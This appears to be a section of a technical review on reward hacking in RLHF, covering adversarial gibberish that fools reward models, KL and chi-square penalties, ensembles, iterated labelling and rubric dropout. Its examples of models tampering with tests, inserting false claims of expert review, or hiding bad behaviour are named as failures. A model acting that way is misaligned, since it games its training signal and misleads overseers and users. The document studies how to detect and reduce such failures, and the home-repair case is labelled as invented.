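For language models, the strongest evidence of large reward errors on text unlike the training data is the gibberish found by Zhang and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning to attack two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. The search needed only the reward model's scores and did not have to produce readable text. They ran two versions of it on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and tested the results on 100 prompts from another collection, with eight outputs per prompt.

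| Text | Llama model, average score | Outputs above GPT-5's answer | Qwen model, average score | Outputs above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | | 8.12 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Search, first version | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Search, second version | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

One test prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The Llama-based model gave GPT-5's story 30.63 points and a string of programming terms, punctuation and scraps of several languages 43.75. A person can see at once that the string doesn't answer the request, which makes this error different from a preference for long or flattering answers.

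The low scores for random strings rule out a crude version of the off-manifold explanation, in which any input unlike the training data scores highly. They are consistent with the counting argument, which concerns the highest score among such inputs, not the average.

The maximum score among random strings can be far above their average. For the Llama-based model, the spread among the eight random strings for each prompt suggests a standard deviation of about 0.64, which puts GPT-5's average score about 33 standard deviations above the random strings' average. If the scores followed a normal distribution that far out, about one random string in 10²³⁰ would beat GPT-5's average, so random sampling would never find one. But there are about 10¹⁰⁴⁶¹ possible strings of 2,048 tokens, so more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them would beat it. Nobody can check the distribution at such extremes, so the calculation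 shows only that a reward model can score nearly all nonsense correctly and still leave a vast number of exceptions for an optimizer to exploit.

The attacks also worked on prompts the search had not trained on. Both versions of the search worked against both reward models, but they were trained separately for each. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether strings that fool one reward model also fool the other, so we can't tell whether the two models share particular errors.

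### What a trained policy can reach

The gibberish shows that the reward models have extreme errors, but not that ordinary training would exploit them. The search had no KL penalty, and its outputs were gibberish from the start. Before any training, 9 of the 800 outputs from the second version scored above GPT-5's answers, so the search had some successes to build on.

A policy that starts out writing fluent text would almost never produce such a string. Reinforcement learning reinforces only outputs that the policy samples, so a high-scoring string doesn't affect training if the policy never writes it.

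The policy might still approach gibberish gradually if a small amount of it earned slightly more reward. But when the researchers shortened the strings from one attack on the Llama-based model, even the first 1,792 tokens scored below GPT-5's average. The score jumped from about 7 to above 30 only when they included the last 256 tokens. A policy would therefore have gained little from writing only the beginning of these strings.

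A KL penalty adds a second barrier. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, the usual form of the penalty is large when the policy gives substantial probability to text that the reference policy finds improbable. Suppose the reference policy gives each token of a 2,048-token string a probability of 1 in 100,000. A policy that always wrote this string would have a KL divergence of

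2,048 × log(100,000) ≈ 23,600 nats

With β = 0.1, the penalty would be about 2,360 points. The best attack on the Llama-based model scored only about 26 points above GPT-5's average, so a policy would score far higher after the penalty by writing ordinary answers.

The penalty does not rule out every string unlike the training data. At β = 0.1, a gain of 26 points would offset the penalty on about 23 tokens as improbable as these. A short burst of nonsense could therefore outweigh its penalty if it raised the score enough. So could a repetitive string, because language models assign repeated text a higher probability after the first few repetitions. Lowering β to 0.001 would reduce the penalty on the whole string to about 24 points, slightly less than the gain. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise warns that a small β moves the policy farther from the reference and can make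 training prone to reward hacking.

Agents in simulated worlds face a different restriction, because they can produce inputs only through their actions. Leike and colleagues contrast this with most attacks on classifiers, which can use any input. An Atari agent cannot change one pixel at will, so the reward model receives only screens that the game can produce. The frozen-reward experiment shows that training can exploit a reward model even under this restriction.

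Exploits can be hard to learn even when they are available. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained models on coding tasks whose checking programs had deliberate loopholes. The models learned to exploit the loopholes slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the measure of reward hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. The checkers were programs, not learned reward models, so the result is only indirect evidence about how fast a policy would find errors in a reward model.

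### How far recent training runs drift

Language models can stay close to their starting point on each token and still change considerably over a whole answer. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) tracked how far models drifted when trained with DPO, which learns from preference comparisons without a separate reward model. Across eight runs, the average KL divergence rose from 0.022 to about 0.08 nats per token and then levelled off.

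That is far below the 11.5 nats per token in the gibberish example, so the policy does not appear to have drifted to random tokens. But over a 200-token answer, 0.082 nats per token adds up to about 16 nats, roughly the divergence from choosing the best of 36 million draws. Such a policy could still write fluent text while strongly favouring answers that were once very rare. The measurements used correct answers to one extraction task, and the paper notes that drift on other tasks may be larger.

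A fixed limit on drift in a model's responses can still let other parts of the model change. In the reinforcement learning runs of *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026), the divergence measured on responses stayed nearly flat, but the probabilities that the model assigned to the prompts kept drifting from their starting values. This is weak evidence about reward errors because the training prompts came from a fixed source, so the change in their probabilities did not expose the reward model to unfamiliar prompts.

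The most direct evidence that reward hacking involves unusual outputs comes from Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They trained reward models to compress each response into a short list of numbers, z, that keeps the information relevant to human preferences. They then measured how far responses written after reinforcement learning lay from responses written before it:

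D² = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)

Here m is the average of the earlier responses and S is their covariance, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Dividing by this variation makes distance from m count for more in directions where the earlier responses vary little. If the earlier responses follow a normal distribution, the researchers can calculate the probability that one of them would lie at least as far out as a new response. They flag the new response if that probability is below a threshold such as 1%.

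Across 4 language models and 15 datasets, the responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were clear outliers from the policy's earlier responses, while normal responses stayed close to them. So hacked responses in real training do seem to be unusual for the policy.

It is less certain whether these responses are off-manifold. The distances depend on the reward model's compressed representation, which keeps the information that affects its scores, so a response with an extreme score may look extreme there even if its wording is ordinary. Miao and colleagues describe hacked responses that are very repetitive or overly cautious, and a policy can write both kinds in fluent language. A refusal may be an unusual answer to a harmless question but a common answer to a dangerous one.

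Distance from the policy's earlier responses is also not the same as distance from the reward model's training data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) compares the policy's outputs with the training data using the chi-square divergence, χ². If p is the probability of a prompt and response under the policy and q is their probability in the training data, χ² is the average of (p/q)² over the training data, minus 1. A standard inequality then gives

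average error on the policy's outputs ≤ √(L (1 + χ²))

where L is the reward model's mean squared error on the training data. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, an L of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. If χ² reaches 99, the limit is 1, so good performance on the training data no longer guarantees anything about the policy's outputs. If the policy writes something that the training data could never contain, χ² is infinite, however small the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy.

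## Telling the explanations apart by changing the training or the search

An investigator can diagnose an exploit by measuring where it lies, or by changing the training or the search and seeing whether the exploit goes away. The second method works only if the investigator writes down beforehand what each explanation predicts. Errors on the data need two columns, one for fitting errors and one for label errors, because the two respond to different remedies.

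| Change | Errors off the data | Fitting errors on the data | Label errors on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the optimizer near the data but select just as hard | Exploits disappear | Exploits remain | Exploits remain |
| Penalize disagreement among several reward models | Helps if the models extrapolate differently | Helps if the models make different mistakes | Does not help |
| Label the optimizer's own outputs and retrain | Helps until the search finds another uncovered region | Helps | Helps only if the new labels are better |
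| Add more ordinary data | Helps little | Helps, but slowly if the errors are rare | Does not help |

Only the first and last rows distinguish errors outside the data from fitting errors within it. The first row also requires selecting just as hard, which is difficult to do.

### Keeping the optimizer near the data

A KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, but it also weakens selection among ordinary outputs. In the earlier example with 10,000 ordinary responses, a strong enough penalty prevented the failure even though the overrated response was within the data. So a penalty that works does not prove that the errors were outside the data.

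Published results show signs of this weaker selection. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment with an 8-billion-parameter policy, the KL penalty that reduced sycophancy also undid 26% of the gain in helpfulness. Gao and colleagues likewise found that a penalty acted much like stopping training early.

A fairer test compares policies with and without the penalty at the same proxy reward. Investigators can also use best-of-n with a large fixed n, which applies strong selection while drawing every candidate from the reference policy.

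Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, worked out how far a policy can safely move from its reference policy. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, explains that the reference policy represents the behaviour a designer had in mind, or the behaviour that supplied the training data. Let P be the proxy reward and T the true reward, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The 2024 paper calls P a correlated proxy if its correlation r with T is positive under that policy. It defines reward hacking as optimizing a correlated proxy and getting a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy does. This definition excludes proxies that were never related to the goal and results that are merely mediocre.

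They prove that

gain in T ≥ (1/r) · [gain in P − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

where χ² is the chi-square divergence of the new policy from the reference policy. The proof is short. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for, P − rT, has variance 1 − r² under the reference policy. Changing the policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². At most √((1 − r²) χ²) of the proxy gain can therefore come from error, and the rest must come from rT.

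Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem covers only policies that produce only outputs the reference policy could also produce. Their description of reward hacking, however, sounds like the off-manifold explanation, because it involves reaching unfamiliar states where the correlation breaks down. In the theorem, √(1 − r²) measures the proxy's error on ordinary outputs, and χ² measures how much a policy could amplify that error.

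Best-of-n sampling has a chi-square divergence of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) from the reference policy. If r is 0.9 and proxy scores follow a normal distribution, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.7 standard deviations at n = 10. At n = 100 it no longer guarantees any gain, even though every output is still an unmodified sample from the reference policy.

The choice of divergence matters most for very rare outputs. KL divergence weights each output by the logarithm of how much more likely it has become, while chi-square divergence uses the ratio itself. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, a policy raised the probability of some outputs from one in a billion to one in a thousand, which added only about 0.014 to the KL divergence. The same change adds about 1,000 to the chi-square divergence, so a chi-square penalty closes the loophole Kwa and colleagues found.

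For agents that act over many steps, what the divergence compares also matters. The usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare occupancy measures, the distributions of states and actions that the policies visit over time. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions but drove blood glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two comparisons are equivalent.

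The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-square on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
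| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The occupancy penalty clearly helped with glucose control. For the language model, chi-square beat KL by only 0.13, which is less than the variation between the KL runs. The first three tasks use hand-written reward formulas, not learned rewards, so they give little evidence about where a reward model's errors lie. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition, in which a weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty.

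### Penalizing disagreement among reward models

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* trained five reward models on identical comparisons with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. One took the average, one took the lowest score, and one used

average score − λ · (variance of the scores)

so that outputs on which the models disagreed lost reward. With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, the lowest score and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, even after the researchers had flipped 25% of the training labels. Plain averaging did overoptimize with the flipped labels.

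With reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 to these methods prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold reward.

In the best-of-n experiment, the policy that supplied the candidates had also written the responses in the training comparisons, so the ensemble was catching errors on outputs from the reward models' own training distribution. Disagreement among the reward models therefore does not only detect off-manifold inputs.

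Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, five fine-tuned from each of five pretraining runs. The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, but two models from different pretraining runs usually picked different winners from the same 16 responses. The disagreement grew as reinforcement learning continued.

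Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they shared one. On Reddit summaries, as judged by a larger reward model, best-of-n beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from different runs.

Ensembles cannot remove errors that all their members share. Write the error of reward model i on response y as

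eᵢ(y) = s(y) + uᵢ(y)

where s is the shared part and uᵢ is specific to that model. When we subtract one model's score from another's, s cancels, so no measure of disagreement can reveal it. Averaging k models divides the variance of the specific part by k and leaves the shared part alone. If each part contributes half of the error variance, five models still leave 60% of it, and no number of models can bring it below 50%. If all five models overrate a flattering wrong answer by 2 points, the variance penalty on that answer is zero.

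Eisenstein and colleagues found several exploits of this kind. When they trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members. Training a summarizer with the ensemble doubled the length of its summaries. Another summarizer, trained for factual consistency, wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave it fewer chances to make errors.

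Models can share an error because they all learned it from the same biased labels, or because they all extrapolate in the same way, for example by continuing to reward length beyond the longest training answer. Their agreement therefore does not show that the error lies within the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues favour extrapolation, pointing out that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data. The lists are hard to classify because they made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected training answers, so the format was familiar but the labels did not favour it overall.

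### Labelling the optimizer's outputs or adding ordinary data

In iterated reward learning, people judge the latest policy's outputs, a developer retrains the reward model on those judgements, and the cycle repeats. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of this with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses to 1,000 prompts in place of people.

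They compared training the reward model on all the labels so far, on the latest 1,000, and on a mixture of 1,000 from all rounds. In each case the policy restarted from its original state. With the first round's reward model, the gold reward turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round it stayed positive at that distance with all three methods. Training on all the labels worked best, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained.

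Two of the methods used no more labels per reward model than the first round did, so the amount of data cannot explain their improvement. They labeled different outputs, and either explanation could account for why that helped. The new labels cover regions that the optimizer has just reached, which would help correct off-manifold errors. They would also help correct on-manifold errors, because an optimized policy produces more of the ordinary outputs that the reward model overrates.

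Wolf and colleagues would have needed another group of reward models, trained on the same number of extra labels for ordinary outputs, to separate these possibilities. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* varied the amount of ordinary data and found that more of it raised the final gold reward, and that ensembles raised it further. Neither experiment compares the effect of labeling an ordinary output with that of labeling an optimized one.

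Beigi and colleagues compared several remedies on the same tasks. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, the table shows how much of the increase in each unwanted behaviour each remedy undid. "Gaming tests" means hard-coding the expected answers or tampering with the tests instead of solving the problem.

| Remedy | Sycophancy | Answer length | Gaming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 41% | 40% | 25% |
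| Averaging several reward models | 53% | 61% | 31% |
| Retraining on examples found through disagreement | 60% | 72% | 39% |
| Retraining on exploits found by a search policy | 73% | 79% | 46% |

Both kinds of retraining did better than the penalty or the average. Exploits found by direct search were more useful than those found through disagreement, which misses errors the reward models share. The ranking was the same for sycophancy and test gaming with two other policies, but all the results come from one preprint.

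Retraining on exploits also changes which outputs count as off-manifold. Once the comparisons include the policy's strange answers, those answers are part of the reward model's training distribution. If the reward model still overrates them, outputs that were off-manifold before retraining are now on-manifold errors. An investigator should therefore keep judging exploits against the distribution recorded before retraining.

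### Whether enough labels would solve the problem

AI safety researchers disagree about whether exploitable reward models are just a problem of sample efficiency, meaning the number of human labels that training needs. Those who think so point out that iterated training corrects itself. If the policy finds an exploit, the exploit appears among the outputs that people judge, and training on those judgements repairs the reward model. The reward model only has to be right about what the current policy writes, not about every possible input. On this view, a less robust reward model just needs more labels, and larger models seem to need fewer.

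The main reply is that the number of labels needed could grow enormously. Suppose an exploit can combine any of 20 stylistic tricks. A reward model that learns the true value of each trick needs about 20 corrections, while one that has to be trained on each combination separately needs about a million. Adversarial training has not made image classifiers fully robust, so there is little reason to expect iterated reward learning, which uses a less direct version of it, to make reward models fully robust.

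Critics also doubt that people can always supply the correction. Some outputs will be too complex for people to judge, and labels may arrive too slowly when a policy needs long training to learn something new. A policy rewarded for bad behaviour may also learn to hide it instead of dropping it once corrected labels arrive. Defenders answer that hacking a reward model usually just makes a policy less useful, and that developers have strong commercial reasons to notice.

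In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, temporary exploitation was not always harmless. When they continued training the previous round's policy instead of restarting it, the policy did not recover from its early overoptimization. Its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, while restarted policies kept improving. This supports the proposed safeguard of returning the policy to an earlier checkpoint whenever new labels reveal an exploit. The extra labels and computation required would also be a rough measure of how much poor robustness hinders training.

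Counting the corrections needed to fix a reward model's errors isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart, because that number also depends on how well the model generalizes from each correction. A few corrections can fix a whole family of off-manifold errors if the model generalizes well, and rare on-manifold errors can each need their own label if it doesn't.

### When the reward is a rubric

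Many developers now reward open-ended answers with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share it marks as met. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics, then tested them on other benchmarks in the same fields. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge graded the answers.

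For an 8-billion-parameter policy on the medical benchmark, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On the science benchmark, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. The two judges applied the same criteria, so the growing difference between their scores suggests mistakes by a judge, not only incomplete rubrics. The training judge often accepted criteria that the stronger judge rejected, but rarely did the reverse.

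Rubric dropout leaves out a random share of the criteria at each training step and scores all answers to the same prompt on the criteria that remain. The table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600.

| Benchmark | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Peak scores with dropout were nearly the same on the medical benchmark and about 2 points higher on the science one, so most of the benefit came from a slower decline. On the science benchmark, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Each condition had only one run.

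As with a KL penalty, we should check whether dropout just weakened the optimization. The reward on the full training rubric stayed within about 1.5 points of its usual level, so dropout did not simply slow training down. On average, dropout changes only the scale of the differences in reward between answers, but it adds noise, especially for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this noise as an intuition for why the method works, not as an established mechanism.

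Repeated criteria cause the same problem as shared errors in an ensemble. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a block removes the requirement 50% of the time. This further improved the stronger judge's scores at every model size tested.

The improvement from dropout does not show whether the judge's mistakes were inside or outside the data. Dropout changes which answers earn reward but not which ones the policy can reach, so it could reduce exploits of either kind. The answers late in training without dropout do look unlike the starting policy's: many consisted of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

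### A procedure for one exploit

In this invented example, a company trains an assistant to answer questions about home repairs. After reinforcement learning, 60% of its answers falsely claim that a licensed electrician has checked them. The company wants to know whether the reward model erred on answers like those in its training data or on answers unlike them.

1. Isolate the error. The investigator takes 200 answers with the claim and deletes only that sentence. The reward model scores the version with the claim higher in 190 cases, by 1.5 points on average. The company's usual raters prefer the version without it in 160 cases, so their labels are unlikely to have taught the error.

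2. Look for it in ordinary outputs. Among 20,000 answers from the reference policy, 40 contain the claim, or 1 in 500. In these answers too, the claim adds about 1.5 points. The reward model's training comparisons contain 60,000 answers from an older model, and only 6 of them include the claim. The exploit is therefore uncommon but ordinary for the reference policy, and nearly absent from the comparisons.

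3. Search hard without leaving the reference policy. With best-of-n at n = 500, a set of candidates includes the claim 63% of the time, and 55% of the winners contain it. The reward model picks the claim in most cases where it is available, so reinforcement learning did not have to invent strange text to find this exploit.

4. Compare several reward models, preferably with different pretraining. In five models the claim adds between 1.2 and 1.6 points. They share the error, so penalizing disagreement would not remove it. This result says nothing about where the error lies.

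5. Retrain with equal numbers of new labels from different sources. Each new reward model gets 200 extra comparisons from the usual raters. The investigator then restarts the policy from the same checkpoint and optimizes it until it has moved equally far from the reference policy and gained a similar amount of proxy reward.

| Source of the 200 new comparisons (invented results) | Answers with the claim after retraining |
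|---|---|
| No new comparisons | 60% |
| Random answers from the reference policy | 58% |
| Answers from the optimized policy | 9% |
| Reference-policy answers selected because they contain the claim | 11% |

The last row is the control missing from the published experiments. Collecting its answers requires sampling about 100,000 from the reference policy. The collected answers work almost as well as the optimized policy's answers, so the reward model needed more examples of the claim, but not from outside the reference policy's distribution. Random ordinary answers hardly helped because 200 comparisons would include only about one answer with the claim.

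In this invented case, the exploit is a fitting error on the reference policy's distribution, in a part the original comparisons barely covered. The company should collect comparisons that target the claim. A tighter KL penalty would also reduce the exploit, but it would prevent some real improvements.

Other results would have led to different diagnoses. If none of the 20,000 ordinary answers had contained the claim, its rate would probably have been below about 1 in 6,700. If best-of-n had then failed to find it and only training on the optimized policy's answers had fixed the error, the off-manifold explanation would fit better. If the raters had preferred the false claim in step 1, more labels from them would have reinforced the error, and the company would have needed raters who could check whether an electrician had really seen the answer.
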